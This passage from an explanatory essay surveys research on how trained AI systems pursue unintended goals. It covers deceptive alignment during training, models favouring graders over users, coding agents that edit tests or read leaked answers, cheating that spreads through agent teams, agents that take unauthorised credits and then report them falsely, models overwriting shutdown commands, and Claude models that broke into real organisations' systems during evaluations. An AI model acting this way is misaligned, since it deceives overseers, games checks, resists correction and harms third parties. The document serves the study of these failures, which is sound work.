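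Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 108 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had encountered before. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross had the most influence on what agents pursued and the colour black had the least, although the rewards were the same for every object.

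Most of the agents trained in two stages, with a different object in each. After the second stage, they still valued features of the first object, even when those features no longer earned reward. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. An agent that trains on red rings and then on red crosses may therefore value red highly and crosses only a little. Reversing the order could change its preferences significantly.

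Developers also train language models in stages, starting with human writing. If early goals persist, a model might keep some of the values in that writing, good or bad, through its later training on tests and proofs. But Brown and Young's agents only navigated mazes, so we can't infer from these results how strong the effect would be in a language model.

Brown and Young also checked whether they could summarise an agent's choices by giving each object a score. As in a reward model, the difference between two scores determines how likely the agent is to choose one object over the other. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest. The agents therefore behaved roughly as if they had a utility function over objects, including some they had never seen. Nobody had written that function, and it differed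 from the reward function in the code.

### Three kinds of error

Maier and colleagues argue that a trained model never fully satisfies its training objective. They call the opposite belief the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, and find it even in the leading textbook on reinforcement learning, which describes agents whose goal is to maximise their total reward. They divide the gap between a trained model and the best possible one into three parts:

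- **Approximation error.** The network can't represent the best solution, for example because it is too small.
- **Estimation error.** Developers train the model on a limited sample of cases, which differs from what it will meet in use.
- **Optimisation error.** Training ends before it has found the network that best fits the sample.

Suppose the best possible model would have an average loss of 1.00 in real use. The best model that the developers' network can represent has a loss of 1.05, the one that best fits their training data has 1.15, and the one they end up with has 1.18. The approximation error is 0.05, the estimation error is 0.10 and the optimisation error is 0.03, for a total of 0.18.

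The first two of these errors can't be negative, but the optimisation error can be, although Maier and colleagues state that none can. It is negative when a model that stops training early does better on new cases than one that fits its training data as closely as possible, which is one reason developers stop early. The total still can't be negative, and for a real system it will almost certainly be positive, so the main argument holds.

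The coin experiment is mostly a case of estimation error. A larger network or longer training could have reduced the other two errors, but would probably have made the program even better at running to the right.

However, these errors measure only how much worse a model scores, and a poor score need not mean a different goal. A loss of 0.18 could come from thousands of unrelated mistakes, such as an image classifier confusing two breeds of dog. It could also come from a system that competently pursues the wrong thing, which is what people fear from a paperclip maximiser. The three errors rule out a perfect match, but Maier and colleagues need further premises, about strong optimisation and about agents that gain from staying in operation, to conclude that the mismatch is dangerous.

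### When the trained system is an optimiser

The term "inner alignment" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which is about trained systems that are themselves optimisers. Training searches for a network that scores well on the training objective. The network it finds may itself work by searching through possible plans. If so, it must have some standard for comparing them, and that standard may differ from the training objective.

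The program that runs right need not be an optimiser in this sense. It may just move right and jump when something is in the way. If it met a wall it couldn't jump over, it might keep running into the wall. An optimiser with the goal of reaching the right-hand end would look for a way round, so the same error in its goal would be more dangerous.

Hubinger and colleagues also described deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training to stop its developers from changing its goal. Suppose a system in training wants to make paperclips. It could make 10 immediately, after which its developers would retrain it to want something else. Or it could behave perfectly and have a 1% chance of making a million after training. The second plan has an expected value of 10,000 paperclips, so the system behaves perfectly and gets the high scores its developers hoped for.

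This requires much more than a learned tendency to run right. The system must have a goal that concerns what happens after training, represent the fact that training could change that goal, and predict that this risk will eventually end.

### What does reward do?

Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that training a system with reward does not necessarily make it want reward. On Turner's account, the training algorithm uses reward as a signal to strengthen whatever computations led to it, and this shapes what the system does. The textbook description of reinforcement learning, taken literally, implies instead that a trained agent would want reward.

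*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a definition of a cognitive pattern as a computation within an AI that influences its actions. One of Turner's examples is, roughly, "if there is rubbish near the centre of view, grab it". A cleaning robot with this pattern would earn plenty of reward, so training would strengthen the pattern, even though the pattern does not refer to reward.

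This limits what we can conclude from the delusion box, which lets an agent fake its own inputs. AIXI would use the box because it is designed to compare actions by their expected reward. A trained robot compares actions this way only if training happened to make it do so. If the robot has never tampered with its reward, training has never reinforced tampering, and a robot that just grabs rubbish has no reason to start. But Turner's argument doesn't rule out a robot that wants reward, since training could also produce one, and it could score very well.

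People who agree that training can produce the wrong goal still disagree about how often it will. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI argue that powerful AI systems will end up with goals nobody chose, much as in Yudkowsky's reading of the paperclip story. One of their comparisons is with our taste for sweet food. Evolution favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and sweetness went with energy as reliably as the coin went with the right-hand end of the level. Their descendants eventually became clever enough to invent sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy.

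Other researchers expect ordinary training to produce roughly the goals developers intend, and some evidence supports them. In the June 2026 OpenAI paper *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They compared this model with one that had the same amount of training on ordinary data.

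The model trained on the special conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests that were not part of its training. It improved by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53 and was significantly worse on only three. In another version of the experiment, all the special conversations were about health. That model improved on 17 tests outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. Good behaviour that the model learned in one setting carried over to very different ones, which no one would expect from the coin experiment.

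But every test has a grader, so a model that had learned to work out what graders reward, and to provide it, could also do well on all 53. One result from Jagadeesh and colleagues counts somewhat against this explanation. When they later trained both models to give bad medical advice, the one with the special conversations kept more of its good behaviour elsewhere, though they say the reasons for this need more work. A more direct test would have the grader reward something different from what users want.

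### The grader or the user?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, designed by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception and similar behaviour. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the request showed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model returned 4.

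They hand-picked that example, and a capable model may recognise such an obvious conflict as a test and act accordingly. For their main experiments they therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training, in three steps:

1. They generated thousands of fictional news articles, memos and academic papers about what different parties prefer.
2. They trained two copies of the same model on these documents. For one copy, the documents stated that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) while users prefer for-loops (a longer way). For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round.
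3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and counted how often each used list comprehensions.

If the first copy uses list comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users' preference would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both preferences would have a gap of about zero. The documents need to give the grader and the users opposing preferences because, if they described only the grader's, a model could reasonably infer that users wanted the same thing.

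Højmark and colleagues applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3, which the company had saved during a long run of reinforcement learning. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. These versions often sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leaders, and the average gap across 14 sets of coding tasks tended to grow during training. When the documents described a conflict between users and the leaders, or between either of them and a fictional EU law, the gap changed comparatively little.

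Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty, which more people care about than how a program builds its lists. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can't finish its work without that tool. One copy learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

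| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap rose from 16 points to 78. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents described leaders who wanted the opposite. That result alone would have made the model look very honest.

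The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task made little difference. The model became far more honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a similar pattern on a second task, in which the model is under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

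To check the method, they trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On a set of short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. They also used a version of gpt-oss-120b that the research group Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

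These are good reasons to think that the method measures something real, but the results for o3 are narrow. The main tests involved three coding-style habits and a few honesty tasks, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to those kinds of task. Safety training might also have changed the results, and the researchers can't rule out that something in the documents made the model favour one party for a reason unrelated to its usual aims.

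In separate tests, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 reasoned openly about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, a small difference compared with the large change in the honesty results. They argue, plausibly, that open reasoning is a poor measure because a model can act on a belief without stating it. They mention that Anthropic, using a monitor that reads a model's internal activity, found signs of unstated awareness of graders in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, though a model can be aware of a grader without obeying it.

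In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its training on tasks with checkable answers. This was one person's project for a course, and Olmo 3 probably had much less of this kind of training than o3, so both results could be correct. If they are, reinforcement learning can make a model favour its grader but doesn't always do so.

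### Why more examples may not help

The coin problem has an easy remedy, which is to put the coin in other places during training. The same remedy doesn't work for a model that follows its grader. Suppose that an answer earns 1 point if the grader approves of it and 0 if it doesn't:

| | Grader agrees with the user | Grader is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| **Does what the user wants** | 1 | 0 |
| **Does what the grader rewards** | 1 | 1 |

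Pursuing the intended goal scored higher when the coin was somewhere else, but it scores lower when the grader is mistaken, because the grader assigns the score. Developers can make the grader's mistakes rarer, but even with a perfect grader, pursuing the intended goal would only score as well as trying to satisfy the grader. However, a model that tries to satisfy its grader has to work out what the grader will reward, which may take extra effort or go wrong. A simple habit of doing what people ask might score just as well.

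In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which presents a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A hypothetical example shows why this might happen. Suppose developers train a model on 10,000 practice attempts, split evenly among different kinds of task. With 10 kinds, the model can practise a trick that works on only one kind in 1,000 attempts. With 5,000 kinds, it can practise that trick in only two. In both cases, it can practise a general strategy, such as working out what the grader checks, in all 10,000 attempts, as long as what it learns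 on one task helps with the others.

*Physics of RL* explores the idea with a toy model. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and the model can eventually reach a perfect score either way. In the simplest kind of selection model, if p is the proportion of attempts that involve such reasoning,

change in p ∝ p × (1 − p) × (average reward with it − average reward without it)

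Suppose that reasoning about reward raises reward by 0.1 on average. The right-hand side is about 0.001 when 1% of attempts involve such reasoning and 0.025 when half do, so the trait spreads slowly at first and about 25 times as fast once it is common. If ordinary habits reach a perfect score in the meantime, the difference in reward disappears and the trait stops spreading. In the toy model, more varied training can let reasoning about reward spread widely before that happens, even if it starts out rarer, as long as it gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do.

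*Physics of RL* describes its own assumptions as possibly unrealistic. One is that a model that gets better at a task without thinking about reward gets no better at that task when it does think about reward. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also works across many tasks and isn't reward-seeking. The same could be said of trying to do what the user asked. Training on varied tasks favours general strategies, but it favours satisfying the grader over doing what the user asked only if the grader makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict.

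Aims other than seeking reward could also produce high scores. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are about as plausible and carry different risks. A system that wanted to keep its goals unchanged through training would try to please the grader too, and the experiments on o3 could not distinguish such a system from one that valued the grader's approval for its own sake.

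### A goal with no written definition

In 2012 the LessWrong critic of the paperclip maximiser contrasted exact functions with goals stated in ordinary language. A trained system's goal may be neither. The training process uses an exact function, and the developers may have written their intentions in English. But the system's own goal, if it has one, comes from the numbers in its network, and nobody has written it down.

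Researchers can try to write down a system's goal after training it. Brown and Young did this for their maze agents, using scores that wrongly predicted about one choice in ten. Nobody has comparable scores for everything a language model might be asked to do, and a model may not have a single goal. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, since the same model might try to please users in conversation and graders in coding tasks. Betley suggests describing models by their many cognitive patterns instead of a single goal.

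The program that ran past the coin competently pursued the end of the level, though nobody had defined that as its goal. This weakens the reassuring argument that a machine can't pursue a goal until somebody defines it. It also weakens the assumption that a trained system will maximise the formula its developers wrote, omissions included, as far as possible.

Mistakes are also harder to find in a learned goal than in a written formula. Developers can read a formula before they use it and look for a missing term. To learn what a trained system pursues, they have to think of the goals it is likely to have, then test it in situations where those goals lead to different behaviour. The coin experiment, for example, depended on someone thinking to move the coin.

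## What do current systems do when their objective has gaps?

When Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, his team accidentally trained a language model too far towards high scores from a reward model that measured how positive a text sounded. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the language model learned to steer every text towards a wedding party. Its score depended on the mood of the text it added, so a wedding scored well whatever the prompt.

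Anyone who read a few of these texts would have noticed the problem. Cheating is harder to spot in code, which developers often judge only by automated tests. Much of the research since 2025 has therefore studied coding agents.

### When passing proves cheating

A program can pass its tests whether or not the agent that wrote it was honest. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by making it impossible to pass honestly. It takes ordinary programming tasks and changes the tests to contradict the written instructions. In its simplest example, the instructions ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, but a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. The models were told to put the instructions first, so any model whose program passed had cheated.

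When asked to repair a real software project, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases where one test had been altered, and in 54% of cases where tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one altered test, it cheated in only 2.9% of cases. Some models edited the tests, which the instructions explicitly forbade. Others wrote code that checked for a test's input and returned the expected answer, counted how often the test had called it, or redefined when two values count as equal.

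How often the models cheated depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time with loose prompts, one of which told it to follow the specification and pass all the tests. It cheated 1% of the time with a strict prompt that told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. With the same strict prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time.

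Much of the 92% cheating rate seems to come from an ambiguous instruction. Someone who asks for a program that follows the specification and passes all the tests has given two instructions, and a model that follows the second when they conflict isn't obviously cheating. The 54% rate on larger projects is harder to excuse because those models had the strict prompt, but they also had to keep submitting code for a fixed number of turns. When Zhong and colleagues let them hand the task to a human instead, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

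### Leaving the answers within reach

A careless developer might also leave the answers where an agent can find them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) does this on purpose in 89 tasks. It adds a folder called "admin" that holds the reference solution and the grading tests, and uses monitoring software to record whether the agent opens them.

When given no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions cut the first two rates to 15.9% and 25.0%, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%. When Roth and colleagues told the agents not to read the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol never read it, but Gemini still did in 16.3% of tasks.

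The rates without a warning are weak evidence of cheating, because a note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them. A human programmer who found a worked solution in a project might well use it. In one task, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user, and offered to start again without them. Gemini's 16.3% rate, however, reflects clear breaches of an order. A GLM-5.2 case falls in between, because the model was ordered not to read the folder's contents but reasoned that it might still be allowed to run the files.

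Rates also vary widely between tests. When Roth and colleagues tested the four models other than Gemini, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench but on at most 2% in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 opened the leaked answers most often of the four but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which used 21 games, also found that a model's behaviour in one setting didn't predict its behaviour in another.

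No single figure can therefore describe how often a model cheats. The rates of 78% to 100% also aren't evidence that models have become worse since GPT-5, because changing the prompt can change these rates so much.

### Cheating that spreads

Companies increasingly run teams of agents that read and build on one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads through such teams. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design and analysis of each in advance. They involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

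Each agent received a problem from ImpossibleBench with one faulty test. Its instructions ended with a rule against changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. If it couldn't complete the task, it was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. In most team experiments, the agent could open a record of its teammates' code, usually with each piece labelled as accepted or rejected. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most.

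| What the agent had seen | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work, working alone | 7% |
| An empty record, and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
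| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning in the chat | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, and the same warning | 20% |

The 33% in the second row was mostly due to one sentence in the agents' instructions, which said that code passing the tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the instructions of agents in teams with an empty record, 4 of 68 cheated.

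An agent that sees a teammate's cheat was accepted gets both a method and apparent permission to use it. The method alone has some effect. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat with no hint of where it came from, the number that cheated rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted, and in their written reasoning they often gave the acceptance as their reason.

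This helps explain why rejecting cheats gave so little protection. An agent can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that every honest solution fails. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, 59 also cheated. In experiments where the record simply labelled a cheat as rejected, most agents copied it.

Warnings worked well if they came early. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they received no warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, most agents ignored a warning.

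Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round on Vaid's orders, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, or to only 12% if the honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. But in the networks that worked on a different problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though each network had the same kind of planted cheater. The spread depends on the task, but two problems are too few to say how.

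Cheating could also carry over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat in the first problem's record, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the second problem's record was empty. When the first record had also been empty, 32% did. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference mostly disappeared (39% against 32%).

Every OpenAI model in the study and two small open models cheated more after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

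These agents had a clear written rule, so it's hard to blame the wording of the task. But an automatic check accepted what the rule forbade, and most of the agents followed the check. In that sense, they exploited a misspecified objective. However, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one bad test, so we can't tell from the study how often this happens in ordinary teams.

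### Cheating or poor work?

Some apparent reward hacking may be bad programming. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000). The agents could run tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then combined the features in ways the specification already required.

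Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so the differences appeared only in the hidden ones. On tasks under 10,000 lines, the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was at most 21 percentage points. On tasks over 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking. That seems right for one agent, which had to write a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) and produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. But a program whose features work separately but fail together may just have bugs, which are common in large programs even when nobody is cheating. Stronger models also had smaller gaps, as we would expect if much of the gap came from a lack of skill.

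### Do language models run away with a number?

All these agents had a task they could finish. The paperclip maximiser never finishes, so a test closer to it would give a model a quantity it can keep raising. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) ran such a test on two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

In one task, a model must keep a quantity near a target for 100 steps. The quantity drifts at random, and at each step the model chooses how much to add. The model earns a point for each unit it adds, but if the quantity is more than 10 units from the target, the model loses 10 points for every unit of distance. Both models usually did this well. When they had to control two independent quantities at once, they often did well for a while and then pushed one quantity far past its target.

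In the most extreme published run, GPT-4o mini began by adding 15 units to one quantity, then 20, then 25. By step 99 it was adding 325 units and was 10,984 above the target. It gained 325 points for that step and lost 109,840.

Adding 5 more than last time looks more like a language model continuing a pattern in its own earlier answers than like maximising, even though the behaviour resembles a paperclip maximiser's on a graph. A system maximising its total score would have stopped adding. One maximising only the points for adding could have chosen an enormous number at the start, since the task set no limit. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest pattern continuation as one of the explanations, and they also consider a default tendency to maximise.

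Another task rewarded the models for building up two totals, with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first total from step 11 onwards. On its last step, it gained about 0.9 points for increasing that total and lost 460 for the imbalance. A reminder to balance the two totals helped but didn't prevent such failures.

Both models are old and small, each had only ten runs per task, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no overall failure rates. Their results are a good reason to test current models over long runs, but they aren't evidence that language models have a hidden drive to maximise. The wedding-party model fits the theory better because training raised one score at the expense of everything else, although the result was only text.

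### Taking resources and resisting shutdown

The second premise of the paperclip argument is that most goals give a machine a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research into such behaviour, describes an experiment in which models received an order to shut down partway through a series of maths problems. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed not to.

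*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites a later analysis that attributes much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions. Its own seven office tasks are designed to be more realistic, and each has an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to run short of money, and the agent can either request more or take another team's credits without the finance department's approval. In another, an automatic cost control is about to end a long computation, and the agent can either ask for more time or disable the control.

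Ten models each ran three times on eight versions of each task, for 1,680 runs in all. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The differences between versions imply that about 18 of the 86 cases came from versions whose rules allowed the shortcut, so 5.1% is not a precise measure of disobedience.

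The versions show what made the difference:

- Blocking the official procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210.
- Telling the agent that success was critical had no effect.
- When the rules allowed the shortcut and it was useful, agents took it in about 17 of 210 runs. When the rules allowed it but it was useless, they took it in about 1.

Agents therefore took resources mostly when doing so helped with the task, as the premise predicts, and didn't try to accumulate them. In one run, GLM-5.1 had cut costs as far as it safely could and was still 500 credits short, so it took exactly 500 from another team. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

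Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed all 86 cases and confirmed that in 83 the agent deliberately took a shortcut towards the task's goal. Misreading the rules doesn't explain most of these, because in 69 the agent had opened the relevant rules before acting, and in 74 it had tried the official procedure first. Some agents also gave false reports afterwards, such as describing an unauthorised transfer as approved by finance.

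If reinforcement learning teaches models to seek power, the tendency should grow as training continues. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson looked for this in a small Olmo 3 model in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026). They gave 16 successive versions of the model the same 76 prompts, on topics such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another AI model judged whether each answer expressed power-seeking reasoning.

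The rate was 25.0% after the model had learned from example answers and 38.2% after a stage of training on preferences. It peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, then fell to 11.8% by the end. In a larger version of the model, the rate also fell overall, from 35.5% to 22.4%. A second judge agreed with the first on 88% of answers at the end but only 55% at the peak, so the early rise is doubtful. The overall declines count against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes models more inclined to seek power, but the evidence is limited because the judges read what a model wrote and didn't see what it would do with real tools.

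### Carrying on past the evidence

Models have also caused harm outside simulated offices. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and published a much fuller assessment.

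In each test, a Claude model had to find a piece of secret text on a fictional target's computer. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each run.

Anthropic studied three of the incidents in depth, and the models behaved differently in each:

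- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target.
- **An internal research model** checked whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. It stopped its attack when it realised the mistake, though in most reruns it carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** put a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a real company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

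In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for simulated ones. It later changed its mind, especially about Mythos 5. Its researchers reran the model from points partway through the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model admitted more often that it might cause real harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies shown the same evidence without the rest of the task were also much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness.

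Of these cases, Opus 4.7's comes closest to a misreading of an ambiguous instruction, since the model went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. Ambiguity is a poor explanation of Mythos 5's behaviour, because that model had good evidence that its instructions were wrong and dismissed it. Lack of skill was not the problem in any of these cases, since a less capable model would probably have failed to get in.

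Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. Finding the secret text was a limited goal, so a model that found it would have had nothing left to maximise. But in these incidents the models showed something like the paperclip maximiser's indifference to everything outside its goal.

### Better or worse with capability?

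The theorems about proxies suggest that a stronger optimiser will exploit an error more thoroughly, but the experimental results are mixed. On the software projects in ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more. Within the Claude family, however, newer and more capable models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests shrank as models improved.

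These results are compatible. Cheating often takes skill, so a weak model may try to pass an impossible test and fail. But a stronger model can also do more tasks honestly, and agents seem to cheat mostly when honest work is difficult. Roth and colleagues saw more cheating on the tasks that took models longest. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) asked coding models to make 20 hard repairs to large software projects, after removing the official fixes and cutting off the internet. Nearly every model still looked for a leaked answer, mostly on the hardest problems.

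Gui argues that models learned this habit from training tasks in which the answer really was available. That is plausible and, if true, developers could reduce the habit by cleaning up those tasks. But Gui studied finished models, so the experiment can't show what caused the habit.

If difficulty triggers cheating, a model can improve on every benchmark and still cheat just as often in practice. Suppose a model cheats on 40% of the tasks that are too hard for it and 1% of the rest. If 30% of its tasks are too hard, it cheats on 12.7% of them overall. A better model that finds only 10% of the same tasks too hard cheats on 4.9%. If users then give the better model harder work, until 30% of its tasks are too hard again, the rate returns to 12.7%.

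Training can also change how often models take harmful actions. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic attributes some of the improvement to changes in its training, though it found no single cause of the original fault. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour on a real network could be better or worse.

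A falling rate is also a poor measure of the size of the harm. Marklund and colleagues note that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix the objective afterwards. That is true of a story that ends in a wedding, and of a fake compiler if somebody checks it before using it. It was less true of the malicious package, which outside systems had installed before Anthropic discovered the incident. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same reckless behaviour in earlier models, and the main difference was that the newer model could do more damage.

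## Can a capable system avoid maximising a fixed objective?

Nobody designed the models behind these incidents to maximise a fixed objective while they worked. According to a well-known argument, a sufficiently capable system would act as if it maximised expected utility even without being designed to, because otherwise it would accept a series of trades that was certain to leave it worse off. If the argument is right, there is little point in designing a machine to do something gentler than maximise, and its makers have to find a utility function that is safe to maximise.

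### The money pump

Suppose a machine prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. It will pay a penny to swap what it has for something it prefers.

| Trade | What the machine then holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Apple | 0p |
| Apple for banana | Banana | 1p |
| Banana for carrot | Carrot | 2p |
| Carrot for apple | Apple | 3p |

The machine is back where it started but threepence poorer, and a trader who repeats this a thousand times makes £30. Philosophers call this a money pump. It can't happen to a machine that gives each item a fixed utility, because three numbers can't form a circle in which each is higher than the next.

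The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and Yudkowsky used reasoning of this kind to predict how advanced AI would behave. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Bales (2023) rejects all three claims he finds in the argument: that anyone who violates any of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions is vulnerable to a money pump, that advanced AI will not be vulnerable to money pumps, and that knowing such AI maximises expected utility would help us predict what it will do.

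Circular preferences break only one of the four conditions. Another is that for any option ranked between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good. Nobody has found a money pump that works against a machine that breaks only this condition. Such a machine might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a 1% or 0.0001% risk. That is odd, but each penny removes a risk, so the machine isn't certain to lose.

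Philosophers also disagree about the condition that every pair of options must be comparable. Suppose a machine can't rank a painting against a vase, but prefers the painting to the same painting with a scratch. It might swap the painting for the vase and then the vase for the scratched painting, leaving it with something worse than it started with. It can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse. Elliott Thornley has argued that money pumps therefore don't force an AI to have complete preferences, although Bales suspects that they at least constrain its behaviour.

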